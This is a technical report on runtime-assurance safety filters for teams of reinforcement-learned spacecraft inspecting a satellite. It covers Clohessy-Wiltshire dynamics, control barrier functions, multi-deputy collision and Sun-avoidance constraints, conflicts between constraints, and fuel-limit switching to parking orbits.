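# Runtime assurance for satellite inspection by several reinforcement-learned spacecraft

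## The inspection task and the safety filter

In satellite inspection, one spacecraft examines another up close in orbit, usually with a camera. The passive satellite is the chief, and each controlled spacecraft that inspects it is a deputy. Several small deputies can photograph one chief together, each taking its thrust commands from a policy, a neural network trained by trial and error in simulation. Engineers cannot verify such a network for every possible situation, so they put a separate component, the safety filter, between the network and the thrusters. During flight, the filter checks each command and changes any that would lead to a collision, a blinded sensor or another forbidden state. This practice is called runtime assurance (RTA).

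### Reasons for inspection, and for several deputies

Operators need to know a satellite's condition before they repair it or dispose of it. NASA, in *Getting SSPICY*, calls inspection a precursor to capturing dead satellites and then repairing or removing them. Starfish Space's Otter, the spacecraft for NASA's SSPICY mission, reached orbit on 1 October 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *NASA SSPICY mission to inspect up to four dead U.S. objects*. From early 2027 it should come within hundreds of yards of its targets and record their spin rate, orientation and surface condition. An earlier inspector, built by the Japanese company Astroscale, flew around a discarded rocket stage at about 50 metres in July 2024 and found no substantial damage, according to *Space-junk scout captures amazing fly-around footage of discarded rocket in orbit (video)*.

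Each of these missions uses a single inspector, so the evidence for using several comes from simulation. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Multiagent Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and Hobbs (2024) tested trained policies with one to five deputies around the same chief. With one deputy, even the best configuration completed only about 90% of its inspections. With three or more, every configuration completed all of them, and in most cases the inspections also took less time. A safety filter kept the deputies from crashing during training. In a larger team, each deputy has more spacecraft to avoid.

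### Motion around the chief

Two spacecraft in low orbit each travel at several kilometres per second, but only their relative motion matters for inspection. Researchers describe this motion in Hill's frame, a coordinate system centred on the chief. The x axis points away from Earth, the y axis points along the chief's direction of travel, and the z axis is perpendicular to the orbital plane. The frame turns once per orbit, so Earth always lies in the same direction.

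If the chief's orbit is circular and the deputy stays close, the deputy's motion in this frame follows the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations:

$$\ddot{x} = 3n^2x + 2n\dot{y} + F_x/m$$

$$\ddot{y} = -2n\dot{x} + F_y/m$$

$$\ddot{z} = -n^2z + F_z/m$$

One dot marks a velocity and two dots an acceleration. Here n is the rate at which the chief orbits Earth, m is the deputy's mass, and F is the thrust along each axis. The term 3n²x pushes the deputy outward if it is farther from Earth than the chief, and inward if it is nearer. Because the frame rotates, the terms with 2n make a deputy that is moving forward drift outward and one that is moving outward fall behind. The term −n²z pulls the deputy back towards the chief's orbital plane, so without thrust it oscillates through that plane, completing one cycle per orbit.

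van Wijk, Dunlap and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection Using Illumination*, used values that most later studies kept: a 12 kg deputy, up to 1 newton of thrust per axis, and n = 0.001027 radians per second, which makes one orbit last about 102 minutes. Full thrust on one axis then gives 0.083 m/s². At x = 100 m the term 3n²x gives about 0.0003 m/s², some 260 times less. The thrusters easily win over short times, but the natural terms act all the time and cost no fuel.

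A deputy without thrust can stay still relative to the chief only if it is directly ahead of or behind it on the same orbit. Anywhere else it drifts, and a planner can use that drift to move the deputy between viewpoints. When Pilone and Bucchioni (2026), in *An intelligent satellite must do nothing well*, gave a fuel-aware planner this option, it selected drifting in 63% of its decisions. Its fuel use, measured as delta-v (accumulated change in velocity), fell from 6.8 to 3.4 m/s.

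The equations leave out Earth's oblateness, air drag and the pressure of sunlight. In *Chance-Constrained Inspection Viewpoint Sequencing for On-Orbit Servicing via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Carer and Abdin (2026) estimated that the effect of oblateness on two spacecraft tens of metres apart in a medium-altitude orbit was less than a millimetre over a half-hour transfer. That is far below the navigation errors in their model, but the estimate does not apply directly to the lower orbits of the other studies.

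### Which points count as inspected

van Wijk and colleagues also supplied the coverage model on which the later studies build. The chief is a sphere of 10 m radius with points spread evenly over its surface, 99 of them in the version of Hamilton, Dunlap and Hobbs (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Choice on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Space Controls*, and 100 in the multi-deputy study. A point counts as inspected once a deputy has it in view while the Sun shines on it.

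A point is "in view" if the curve of the sphere does not hide it from the deputy. For a deputy at distance d from the centre, the angle between the direction to the deputy and the direction to the point must have a cosine of at least 10/d. A deputy has 40% of the surface in view from 50 m and 45% from 100 m. The model has no range limit except that the exercise ends at 800 m, and sharpness does not fall with distance, so backing away can only improve coverage. With a real camera, backing away would help less. In the 2023 study the sensor always points at the chief, whereas in the multi-deputy study each deputy has a 20-degree field of view and must turn its own body to aim the sensor.

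The sunlight condition sets a minimum time for a complete inspection. Because Hill's frame turns once per orbit, the Sun appears to circle the chief once per orbit, in the x-y plane and at the rate −n. Half of the sphere is lit at any moment, and a point that has just passed into the dark stays there for half a circuit, so van Wijk and colleagues put the shortest possible complete inspection at about 3,060 seconds. Extra deputies can help a team get closer to this limit but not beat it, because moving the cameras does not light a dark point.

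The team ran the experiments separately with two light models. The simpler one traces a line from the point to the Sun and checks whether the sphere blocks it. The stricter one, the Blinn-Phong model from computer graphics, also computes how bright the point looks and rejects points that are too dark or too bright. The team trained ten policies per light model from different random starting values and ran each policy 100 times.

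| Light model | Points inspected | Delta-v | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line to the Sun | 99.83% | 18.08 m/s | 3,217 s |
| Blinn-Phong | 98.82% | 16.25 m/s | 3,181 s |

All of these are interquartile means, averages over the middle half of the results. They suit a comparison of typical performance, but they leave out the worst quarter of the runs, where accidents would most likely appear, and the published results include no collision rate. The chief also stays still in Hill's frame and never enters Earth's shadow. A dead satellite may well tumble. The Starlink satellite described in *Doomed SpaceX Starlink satellite photographed from orbit* (Wall, 2025) was tumbling a day after it failed.

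### How a policy learns, and why it may still crash

In reinforcement learning, a program acts in a simulated environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts itself to increase the total reward. In the 2023 study, the policy received eleven numbers every ten seconds: the deputy's position and velocity, the Sun's angle, the count of inspected points, and the direction of the largest uninspected cluster. It then output three thrust values.

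The training method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), uses two networks. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from the current state. The actor sets the thrust and is the only network used in flight. Training makes an action more probable when it yields more reward than the critic predicted, and less probable when it yields less. "Proximal" refers to a limit on how much the actor can change in one update, because a large change can erase what it has already learned.

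The reward in this task has three parts: +0.1 for each newly inspected point, a deduction for delta-v that grows during training to 0.1 per m/s, and −1 for coming within 15 m of the chief's centre. A crash therefore cancels the reward for ten points, and the deputy also loses any reward it would still have collected. Suppose a tighter path saves 2 m/s of delta-v, worth 0.2, but adds a 5% chance of a crash when 20 points remain. The expected loss is 0.05 × (1 + 2) = 0.15, which is less than the 0.2 saved, so the riskier path scores higher.

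A larger penalty would reverse this sum, but training would still maximize an average over the situations the simulation produced. That average does not limit what the network does in states that did not occur in training. Heavy penalties also have side effects. When van Wijk and colleagues set the fuel deduction too high, the deputy learned to end the exercise as quickly as possible.

Recent results support this. Pilone and Bucchioni trained a PPO policy with a fuel penalty and episodes that ended on collision, and it still failed in about 7% of episodes, though they do not define failure further. Carer and Abdin replaced the fixed penalty with one that adjusts automatically during training to keep the share of transfers that enter the forbidden sphere under an explicit cap. The policy stayed within the cap for values from 1% to 20%. This is an improvement for a designer who can accept a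 known rate of violations, but it does not rule out a violation on any particular transfer.

### The barrier filter, step by step

A safety filter leaves the network as it is and acts on its output. Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs (2023), in *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection*, set out the version that most of the inspection studies use. It starts from a function h of the deputy's state (its position and velocity) that is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it is not. The filter then works in a loop:

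1. The policy outputs a requested command, u_des.
2. For each safety constraint, the filter forms the barrier condition, which separates acceptable commands u from unacceptable ones: $\nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)+\alpha(h(x))\ge 0$.
3. The filter solves a quadratic program. Among all commands that satisfy every barrier condition and respect the thrust limits, it finds the u with the smallest squared distance $\|u_{des}-u\|^2$ from the request.
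4. The thrusters execute the result, u_act, and the loop starts again from the new state.

In the barrier condition, f(x) is the motion without thrust, and g(x)u is what the thrust adds. Multiplying their sum by the gradient of h gives the rate at which h changes. The function α is zero when h is zero and rises with h, so the condition lets h fall quickly while the deputy is far from danger, more slowly as the margin shrinks, and not at all once h reaches zero. The function h is a control barrier function (CBF) if some available thrust can always meet the condition. If the requested thrust is already acceptable, the filter passes it unchanged, because no other thrust is closer to the request.

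Plain distance would make a poor h, because thrust is limited and a fast deputy cannot stop at once. Suppose a deputy flies straight at the chief and has 4 m left before contact. At 1 m/s, braking at 0.078 m/s², it needs 6.4 m to stop. It is still clear of the chief, and a collision is already certain. The inspection studies therefore use a braking margin:

$$h=\sqrt{2a_{max}s}+v$$

Here s is the remaining gap, v is the speed along the line to the chief (negative when approaching), and the square root is the highest speed from which the deputy can still stop within s. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) gives a_max = 0.078 m/s². This is slightly below the 0.083 m/s² that full thrust gives, because the formula for a_max subtracts the strongest adverse acceleration from natural motion within the permitted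 region.

Let the policy ask for 0.5 N towards the chief, written −0.5 N, and take α(h) = 0.1h, a value chosen only for illustration. With natural motion left out beyond that allowance, the condition becomes

$$\frac{a_{max}v}{\sqrt{2a_{max}s}}+\frac{u}{m}+0.1h\ge 0$$

and gives these results for a 12 kg deputy:

| Gap s | Approach speed | h | Lowest acceptable thrust | Executed thrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
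| 10 m | 0.30 m/s | 0.95 | −0.91 N | −0.50 N |
| 4 m | 0.75 m/s | 0.04 | +0.84 N | +0.84 N |
| 4 m | 0.79 m/s | 0.00 | +0.94 N | +0.94 N |

In the first row, the request is harmless and the filter passes it. In the second, the filter replaces a push towards the chief with firm braking. The third row shows the edge of the safe set, where the required braking is still within the 1 N that the thrusters can deliver. This makes the set control invariant, meaning that from every state in it, some available command keeps the deputy inside.

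A real deputy has constraints on its distance, its speed and where its sensor points. There may be no single command that satisfies all of them, even if each can be satisfied alone, and the quadratic program is then infeasible. The multi-deputy study handles this with slack variables, which allow a shortfall δᵢ in the barrier condition for constraint i but add a penalty wδᵢ² to the quantity being minimized. With w set to 10¹², the filter breaks a constraint only as a last resort. The two collision constraints, with the chief and with other deputies, have no slack, so a conflict between them would still make the program infeasible. With several deputies, designers must also choose between one filter for the whole team and one per deputy.

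The mathematics also assumes that the filter acts continuously. A deputy approaching at 0.75 m/s covers 7.5 m in the ten seconds between policy decisions, almost twice the gap in the second row above. In the multi-deputy study, Dunlap and colleagues therefore ran the filter every second, while the policy still made a decision every ten seconds. For deputies that fire separate short burns, a shield replaces an unsafe burn with the nearest safe one.

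Carer and Abdin also point out that such a filter guarantees safety only under its assumed model. In one of their examples, a planned transfer just touches the forbidden sphere, and realistic errors in navigation and thrust give the spacecraft a 62% chance of entering it.

The filter can be very effective when the model matches the simulation. Pilone and Bucchioni put a barrier filter with the same kind of braking margin beneath their decision layer and recorded no entries into the forbidden zone in 2,000 episodes, with mean coverage of 99.2%. This is good evidence for the filter, since it puts the true rate of entry below 0.15% with 95% confidence. They report a rate of 33% without the filter, but the size of the drop is weak evidence about learned policies, because they do not name the agent that produced the 33% and the figure is close to the 32.5% for a planner in the same study that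 had lost track of its own position.

### Filters that switch to a backup controller

An older form of runtime assurance uses a simpler backup controller instead of looking for the nearest safe command. It predicts where the deputy would go if the backup took over. The policy's command passes unchanged as long as that predicted path is safe; otherwise, the backup takes over completely. In a latched version, the backup keeps control until a specified condition holds, so that control does not switch back and forth.

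In the braking example, a switching filter with full thrust as its backup would allow the push of −0.5 N until the last moment at which 1 N could still stop the deputy, then brake at 1 N regardless of the policy's output. The barrier filter intervenes earlier and more gently, and the policy can still choose any thrust the constraints allow, including sideways thrust. In their 2023 study, Dunlap and colleagues use switching only for the fuel limit, because a barrier filter needs fuel to enforce the other constraints. For those, they prefer the quadratic program, which handles them all at once without rules about which controller to use.

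## Safety constraints derived for several deputies

A safety filter protects a deputy only from the dangers its designers have written into it as constraints. In their 2023 paper describing the barrier filter, Dunlap and colleagues drew up constraints for a team of inspectors. Most of these concern one deputy and the chief. Others are pairwise, meaning they depend on the positions and velocities of two deputies.

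| Constraint | Concerns | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Separation from the chief | one deputy | centres at least 10 m apart |
| Separation between deputies | a pair | centres at least 10 m apart |
| Distance-dependent speed limit | one deputy | speed at most 0.2 m/s plus 2n times the distance to the chief |
| Sun keep-out cone, sensor on the chief | one deputy | Sun at least 30° from the line of sight |
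| Sun keep-out cone, sensor on another deputy | a pair | Sun at least 30° from the line between the two |
| Keep-in distance | one deputy | at most 1,000 m from the chief |
| Velocity caps | one deputy | at most 1 m/s along each axis |

The list also includes a fuel limit and passive safety, which requires the deputies to avoid collisions even if their thrusters stop. The 10 m separations assume that every spacecraft is a sphere with a 5 m radius. The chief in the coverage model has a 10 m radius, so a filter for that model needs a larger separation.

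### From distance to braking distance

The basic requirement for the chief is that its centre and the deputy's are at least 10 m apart. This tests only whether the two spacecraft are touching now, so a deputy moving too fast to stop in time can still pass it.

Dunlap and colleagues therefore ask where the deputy would come to rest if it started braking at once. As before, s is the remaining gap and v is the speed along the line to the chief, negative during an approach. Sideways motion does not count, because it does not shorten the distance. With a constant braking acceleration $a_{max}$, the deputy stops after $-v/a_{max}$ seconds and covers $v^2/(2a_{max})$ on the way. It stays clear if

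$$s-\frac{v^2}{2a_{max}}\ge 0$$

Solving for the approach speed gives the braking margin that the filter uses:

$$h_1=\sqrt{2a_{max}s}+v\ge 0$$

The keep-in distance has the same form with the direction reversed, since a deputy flying outwards must be able to stop before it reaches 1 km.

The usable braking $a_{max}$ is full thrust less the strongest adverse natural acceleration:

$$a_{max}=\frac{u_{max}}{m}-3n^2r_{max}-2nv_{max}$$

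With 1 N, 12 kg, a limit of 1 km and a cap of 1 m/s per axis, this is 0.0833 − 0.0032 − 0.0021 = 0.0781 m/s². This figure and the other worked examples below are this report's own calculations from values published in the papers. The braking formula is valid only while the deputy stays within the keep-in distance and the velocity caps. These limits have little effect on the result, because natural motion takes up only about 6% of the available thrust.

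### The factor 4 assumes that both deputies brake

Two deputies can also reduce their closing speed together. If each can brake at $a_{max}$, their relative motion slows at $2a_{max}$, and the distance they need is $v^2/(4a_{max})$. With d as the distance between their centres and $v_{ij}$ as the rate at which it changes, the constraint becomes

$$h_2=\sqrt{4a_{max}(d-10\text{ m})}+v_{ij}\ge 0$$

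Dunlap and colleagues explain that the 4 appears because both deputies can slow down. This assumption is easier to see in the more general formula that Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, derived for robots with different acceleration limits. Their square root contains $2(\alpha_i+\alpha_j)$ times the gap, where $\alpha_i$ and $\alpha_j$ are the two robots' limits. Equal limits give the factor 4. If one robot contributes no braking, its alpha is zero and the factor falls to 2.

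For two deputies with 20 m between centres, and so 10 m left before contact, the difference is large:

| Behaviour of the pair | Relative braking | Highest safe closing speed |
|---|---|---|
| Both brake fully | 0.156 m/s² | 1.77 m/s |
| One brakes, the other coasts | 0.078 m/s² | 1.25 m/s |
| One brakes, the other pushes towards it equally hard | 0 | none |

A filter with the factor 4 accepts a closing speed of 1.77 m/s at this distance. If only one deputy then brakes, it needs 20 m to stop but has only 10 m, and the pair reaches contact distance still closing at 1.25 m/s. The other deputy might fail to brake because of a fault, or because it needs its thrust to avoid something else. A designer who does not want to rely on both deputies braking can use the factor 2, which lowers every permitted closing speed by 29%.

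Parikh, van Wijk and Majji (2025) make the same assumption explicitly in *Safe Multi-agent Satellite Servicing with Control Barrier Functions*. They study small cube-shaped modules that move around on a tumbling satellite, and their formula for each pair of modules uses the pair's "combined" braking. One central program chooses both modules' commands, so it can ensure that both brake. In a planar simulation where the modules' paths crossed, this filter prevented the collision. A method based on the modules' exact shapes needed over 50% more total impulse (thrust added up over time) for the same encounter.

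### The speed limit keeps most encounters slow

Close to the chief, the speed limit is much stricter than the separation constraints. Its slope, 2n, is about 0.002 m/s per metre, so a deputy may fly at up to 0.41 m/s when 100 m from the chief and up to 0.22 m/s when about to touch it. Dunlap and colleagues introduced the limit to reduce the risk of a fast collision, reduce the danger from faults, and keep the deputies slow enough to inspect properly.

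Two deputies that meet head-on at 100 m from the chief therefore close at no more than 0.81 m/s. One deputy braking alone can stop the closing motion within 4.2 m, and both braking together can stop it within 2.1 m. With a 10 m gap between them, a pair can exceed the one-deputy limit of 1.25 m/s only if it is more than about 207 m from the chief, and the two-deputy limit of 1.77 m/s only beyond about 333 m. Near the chief, where deputies fly slowly, the designer's choice between 4 and 2 makes little difference.

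Farther out, at 1 km, the velocity caps allow a diagonal speed of 1.73 m/s, so two deputies could approach each other at 3.46 m/s. To avoid colliding, they would need a gap of 38 m if both braked and 77 m if only one did.

The speed limit also provides most of the protection against hitting the chief, because it is stricter than the braking margin until the last 0.3 m before contact. The approach used earlier to illustrate the barrier filter, at 0.75 m/s with a 4 m gap, would break the speed limit by a factor of three. But the limit is defined only relative to the chief, so two deputies could drift toward each other at 0.1 m/s and obey it until they touched. The pair constraint is therefore still necessary, although the speed limit makes it easier to satisfy.

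### Keeping the Sun out of the sensor

In the 2023 model, each deputy's sensor points at the chief and has a 60° field of view. The constraint keeps the Sun out of that view by forbidding positions inside a cone on the chief's dark side. The cone has its tip at the chief, opens away from the Sun, and has a half-angle of 30°. It covers only 7% of all directions from the chief, and positions inside it are poor for inspection because the surface visible from them is mostly dark.

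The cone is hard to avoid because it sweeps round the chief with the Sun once per orbit. A deputy parked in the x-y plane would spend about 17 minutes of every 102-minute orbit inside it. At 100 m from the chief, the edge of the cone advances at 0.1 m/s, which a deputy can easily outrun. At 1 km it advances at 1.03 m/s, slightly faster than the velocity cap allows along one axis, so a deputy there may have to move above or below the orbital plane instead.

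To put this into the filter, Dunlap and colleagues turn the angle into a distance. They find the point on the cone's surface nearest to the deputy, $p_c$, and apply the braking margin to the gap between them:

$$h_{KOZ}=\sqrt{2a_{max}\|p-p_c\|}+v_{pr,c}\ge 0$$

Here p is the deputy's position and $v_{pr,c}$ is the rate at which the gap changes, including the cone's own motion. One sign is worth checking before implementing the formula, because the paper has the Sun rotating at −n but the cone's surface rotating at +n.

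The pairwise version covers a deputy that may have to turn away from the chief to inspect another deputy. It forbids positions from which that turn would bring the Sun into view, even if the deputy never makes the turn. The line between the two deputies has to stay at least 30° from the Sun's direction, because otherwise the deputy farther from the Sun would have the Sun in view when it faced the other. This rules out 13% of possible directions for the line, twice as many as for a single deputy and the chief. A line in the x-y plane comes within 30° of the Sun's direction twice per orbit, for about 34 minutes in all. Two deputies waiting ahead of and behind the chief, where they could otherwise stay without using fuel, would have to move each time. A line tilted more than 30° out of the plane never comes that close to the Sun's direction.

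For the pair, Dunlap and colleagues reuse $h_{KOZ}$ with the relative position and velocity of the two deputies. The square root again assumes that $a_{max}$ is fully available for moving away from the cone. Calculating a braking distance requires a fixed acceleration, and when each constraint is derived separately, only the maximum is known in advance, because the thrust left by the other constraints depends on where the spacecraft are at that moment.

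The formula has a factor of 2, not 4, so it assumes that only one deputy's full acceleration is available. Even that may not be available if a deputy must accelerate one way to stay out of one cone and the opposite way to stay out of another. It cannot do both at full thrust, and at half thrust its stopping distance doubles. Dunlap and colleagues attribute all the failures of separate filters in their simulations to this assumption. A lower $a_{max}$ would leave some thrust in reserve, but the deputies would then have to keep farther from every cone.

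### What "control invariant" proves

Dunlap and colleagues describe each constraint in their final set as control invariant. For the speed limit, a deputy flying inwards exactly at the limit must keep slowing down, because the limit falls as it approaches. Its thrusters must provide this deceleration and also overcome natural motion, which together require at most about 0.008 m/s². The thrusters deliver 0.083 m/s². For the velocity caps, they only need to overcome natural acceleration, which is at most about 0.005 m/s². The thrusters therefore provide at least ten times the acceleration needed to satisfy either constraint.

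*Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) introduced the argument and applied it out to 10 km. It compares a required acceleration of about 0.29 m/s² with a thrust of 1 newton, omitting the mass, apparently by mistake. Dividing the thrust by 12 kg gives only 0.083 m/s², so the proof does not cover the values used. The speed limit may still have been safe, because the condition is stricter than necessary. The 2023 version divides by the mass and satisfies the condition.

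*Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) gives a stronger proof for a speed limit of the same form. It shows that one docking controller obeys the limit at every future step from any start in a certified region, whereas control invariance guarantees only that a suitable command exists. However, the main docking model has unlimited thrust, which matters because its speed limit is much steeper, falling by 0.5 m/s per metre. A spacecraft following this limit inwards at 0.45 m/s would have to brake at 0.225 m/s², more than the 0.2 m/s² available in the paper's thrust-limited case.

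Each of these proofs covers only one constraint, so none rules out an infeasible quadratic program. *Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications* (2023) notes that, in general, each barrier function may be valid on its own while no single command satisfies them all.

*Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (Breeden and Panagou, 2022) gives a small example with the same square-root formula. A vehicle flies into a corner between two slanted walls, and its acceleration is limited separately along each axis. To stop in time, it must brake fully while also pushing fully to the left for one wall and fully to the right for the other. The vehicle could stop for either wall alone, but no command satisfies both constraints.

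The same thing can happen with the 2023 separation constraint. Suppose three deputies are in a line parallel to the y axis, about 100 m from the chief. The middle one is at rest, and the other two approach it from opposite sides at 0.40 m/s, each with 0.6 m left before contact. All three are within the speed limit, and each neighbouring pair satisfies its separation constraint, which permits a closing speed of 0.43 m/s across that gap. But the constraint relies on the middle deputy backing away, and that deputy cannot back away from both neighbours. The outer two therefore have to stop by themselves, which takes each of them 0.96 m at full thrust. Even if all three also thrust sideways as hard as they can, they end up about 0.2 m too close. Passive safety would exclude this encounter, since the deputies would collide if their thrusters stopped, but the braking constraints alone allow it.

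More thrust would help here only if one filter controlled all three deputies. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) gives an exact test for compatibility without thrust limits. Each barrier condition has the form $c_i+d_i\cdot u\ge 0$, where $d_i$ is the direction in which thrust helps satisfy the condition. The conditions are compatible only if the $c_i$ have a nonnegative weighted sum whenever the same positive weights make the $d_i$ cancel. If a filter controls only the middle deputy and expects the others to coast, the two directions are exactly opposite, so they cancel. Near the edge of both constraints, both $c_i$ are negative, so the conditions conflict however strong the thrusters are. A central filter can make the outer deputies brake harder, so its conflict comes only from the 1 N thrust limit. *A Feasibility-Enhanced Control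 Barrier Function Method for Multi-UAV Collision Avoidance* (2026) treats conflicts that occur even without thrust limits as the more basic problem for groups of drones, because no increase in control authority removes them.

Constraints can also come into conflict suddenly. Yang and He (2026), in *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions*, measure the joint margin, the room that all the constraints together leave, in units of acceleration. In one simulated case, a drone had to stay within range of two fixed stations. The joint margin was 12 m/s², but under an ordinary barrier filter it would have fallen to −0.19 m/s² half a second later, even though each constraint still had a positive margin of its own.

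In a demanding task with four drones, the ordinary filter became infeasible in all 20 runs, which began from slightly different states. A version that checked one step ahead and changed course when the joint margin was about to shrink too far completed all 20 runs. It first intervened only one or two seconds before the ordinary filter failed. This is encouraging, but the drones moved in two dimensions without orbital dynamics, and checking one step ahead does not guarantee that a solution will exist later.

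Breeden and Panagou aim to prevent the conflict at the design stage by deriving each barrier function as if the vehicle had less thrust than it does, which leaves some for the other constraints. This is sufficient under certain conditions, including that the constraints do not oppose each other. The three deputies in a line do not meet that condition. For such cases, they give an algorithm that searches for states where no control input satisfies every constraint and removes them from the safe set. They tested the approach on the orientation of a single vehicle, and applying it to a team would require searching the states of several deputies at once.

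For inspection, Dunlap and colleagues rely on simulation instead of a joint proof. Parikh and colleagues warn that several simultaneous encounters could leave their program without a solution, especially with limited thrusters. They saw no such failure, but they used only two modules. Of 500 simulated relocations that used estimated instead of exact positions, 97.6% broke no safety constraint.

### Filters based on the European guidelines

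In 2024, the European Space Agency (ESA) published guidelines for operating safely close to another spacecraft. Two studies from 2026 turn parts of these guidelines into barrier filters, but both cover only a single spacecraft approaching a satellite to capture it.

*Safety-Guaranteed Imitation Learning from Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Meinert, Baldauf and colleagues, 2026) puts a filter behind a neural network trained to copy a slower optimizing controller. The spacecraft first flies around the target outside a keep-out sphere of 10 m radius and stops at a hold point 15 m away. It may then enter the sphere, but only through an approach corridor with a half-angle of 3°, which leaves about half a metre on either side at 10 m. The 2023 list of inspection constraints has no hold points or corridor, because inspection does not require a closer approach.

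The barrier function again includes the braking distance:

$$H=h+\frac{|\dot h|\dot h}{2u_{max}}$$

During an approach, $\dot h$ is negative and the formula subtracts a stopping distance from the remaining margin, as in the derivation for the chief. The acceleration limit of 0.082 m/s² is close to that of the inspection deputies. But for the keep-out sphere, h is a difference of squared distances, which makes the printed formula much stricter. At 15 m from the target, it allows an approach speed of only about 0.15 m/s, compared with 0.88 m/s under the 2023 braking margin and 0.23 m/s under the 2023 speed limit. The European-style filter therefore keeps approaches slow without a separate speed limit.

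The study also tested the optimizing controller without the braking term. Constrained only by the distance to the sphere, the controller reached a state where it could not satisfy both that constraint and the thrust limits. A network trained only to imitate and run without the filter left the approach corridor. With safety-aware training and the filter, the network stayed within the permitted zones. It needed 28 of the available 100 milliseconds per decision on a small microcontroller.

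*Control Barrier Functions for Safe Free-Flying Robotic Spacecraft Operations* (Meinert, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) extends this to a spacecraft with a robotic arm capturing a tumbling target. It uses three quadratic programs in sequence, with each program's safe commands held fixed in the next. The first filters the thrust to keep the spacecraft in the corridor and outside a collision sphere. The second filters the turning commands to keep the target within a 5-degree cone around the sensor's axis and prevent the spacecraft from spinning too fast. The third filters the arm's joints. In 100 simulated captures, every trajectory stayed inside the corridor and the pointing cone and outside the collision sphere. The three programs together took 1.59 milliseconds on average.

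These filters cover orientation, which the 2023 list omits because it assumes that the sensor always points at the chief. But neither study includes the Sun or a second controlled spacecraft. The thrust filter in the later study has to reconcile two zones fixed to the same target. In a team of five inspectors, by contrast, each deputy has four separation constraints and four Sun constraints with the other deputies alone, and those deputies are all moving. Even for the single spacecraft, the evidence that the three filters work together comes from the 100 simulated captures rather than a proof.

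## Fuel limits and safety after loss of thrust

The constraints covered so far are for a deputy with working thrusters and enough fuel. The 2023 list also includes two requirements for a deputy that can no longer thrust: passive safety and a fuel limit of 20 m/s total delta-v. The worked figures below are this report's calculations from published values, unless a study is credited.

### Why the fuel cap stays outside the quadratic program

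On its own, the cap is the easiest constraint to satisfy, because a deputy that stops thrusting can never exceed it. In their 2023 paper, Dunlap and colleagues measure fuel by adding up the thrust on all three axes, regardless of direction:

$$\Delta v=\int\frac{|F_x|+|F_y|+|F_z|}{m}\,dt$$

A 12 kg deputy thrusting at 1 N on every axis uses 0.25 m/s of delta-v each second and reaches the 20 m/s limit in 80 seconds.

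Let h be the delta-v that remains. A barrier condition on h would require

$$|F_x|+|F_y|+|F_z|\le m\,\alpha(h)$$

so the permitted thrust would shrink to zero as the fuel ran out. Take α(h) = 0.1h, as in the earlier braking example, with 0.5 m/s left. The deputy may then use at most 0.6 N in total. If it is 4 m from contact and approaching at 0.79 m/s, it needs 0.94 N to brake, and the quadratic program is infeasible. A more permissive α would not help, because stopping takes 0.79 m/s of delta-v and the deputy has only 0.5. It needed to save fuel earlier, but the barrier condition does not calculate what a later manoeuvre will cost.

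Dunlap and colleagues therefore leave the cap out of the program. Enforcing the other constraints can take extra fuel. In *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues (2024) trained single deputies with and without a filter. Deputies with the filter typically used 15.9 m/s of delta-v per inspection, and those without it used 10.9 m/s. The team attributes the 5 m/s difference, a quarter of the 2023 cap, to the extra thrust needed to avoid unsafe states.

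### Switching to a parking orbit

The 2023 solution puts the cap in a separate switching filter, which works as follows:

1. From the deputy's current state, it simulates a backup controller steering the deputy onto a parking orbit, a closed path around the chief that needs no fuel.
2. It adds the fuel for this manoeuvre to the fuel already spent.
3. If the total stays within the cap, it passes the requested command.
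4. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over and stays latched.

The backup is a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard feedback controller that balances tracking error against thrust. It also responds to accumulated error, because its target keeps moving along the orbit.

To park, a deputy 100 m farther from Earth than the chief has to change its velocity by only 0.21 m/s if it is at rest, and by 0.61 m/s if it is flying at the speed limit in exactly the wrong direction. The filter also needs a small fuel margin, because its prediction starts from the current state and leaves out the command it is about to pass. That command can use 0.25 m/s in one second at full thrust, and undoing its effect can take another 0.25 m/s.

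Dunlap and colleagues tested the filter on one deputy for 7,000 seconds, slightly more than one orbit, with the 20 m/s cap. They replaced the learned policy with a controller designed to waste as much fuel as possible. The filter switched before the deputy reached the cap, and the deputy settled on a parking orbit and used no more fuel for the rest of the simulation. This shows the mechanism can work, but one run isn't enough to estimate a failure rate.

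### Conditions for a parking orbit

The conditions come from solving the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations without thrust. With a subscript 0 for starting values, the position along the direction of travel is

$$y(t)=y_0-3(2nx_0+\dot y_0)\,t+\left(6x_0+\frac{4\dot y_0}{n}\right)\sin nt-\frac{2\dot x_0}{n}(1-\cos nt)$$

The sine and cosine terms repeat every orbit, but the term proportional to t grows without limit unless

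$$\dot y_0=-2nx_0$$

This condition is sensitive to error. If the y-velocity is off by 1 mm/s, the deputy drifts 18 m per orbit, or about 260 m per day. A real parked deputy would need occasional corrections, so the cap has to leave some fuel for them.

Once the condition holds, the motion simplifies to

$$x(t)=x_0\cos nt+\frac{\dot x_0}{n}\sin nt$$

$$y(t)=y_0-\frac{2\dot x_0}{n}+\frac{2\dot x_0}{n}\cos nt-2x_0\sin nt$$

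This is an ellipse, twice as long in y as in x, with its centre at $y_0-2\dot x_0/n$. To centre it on the chief, the deputy also needs

$$\dot x_0=\frac{n}{2}y_0$$

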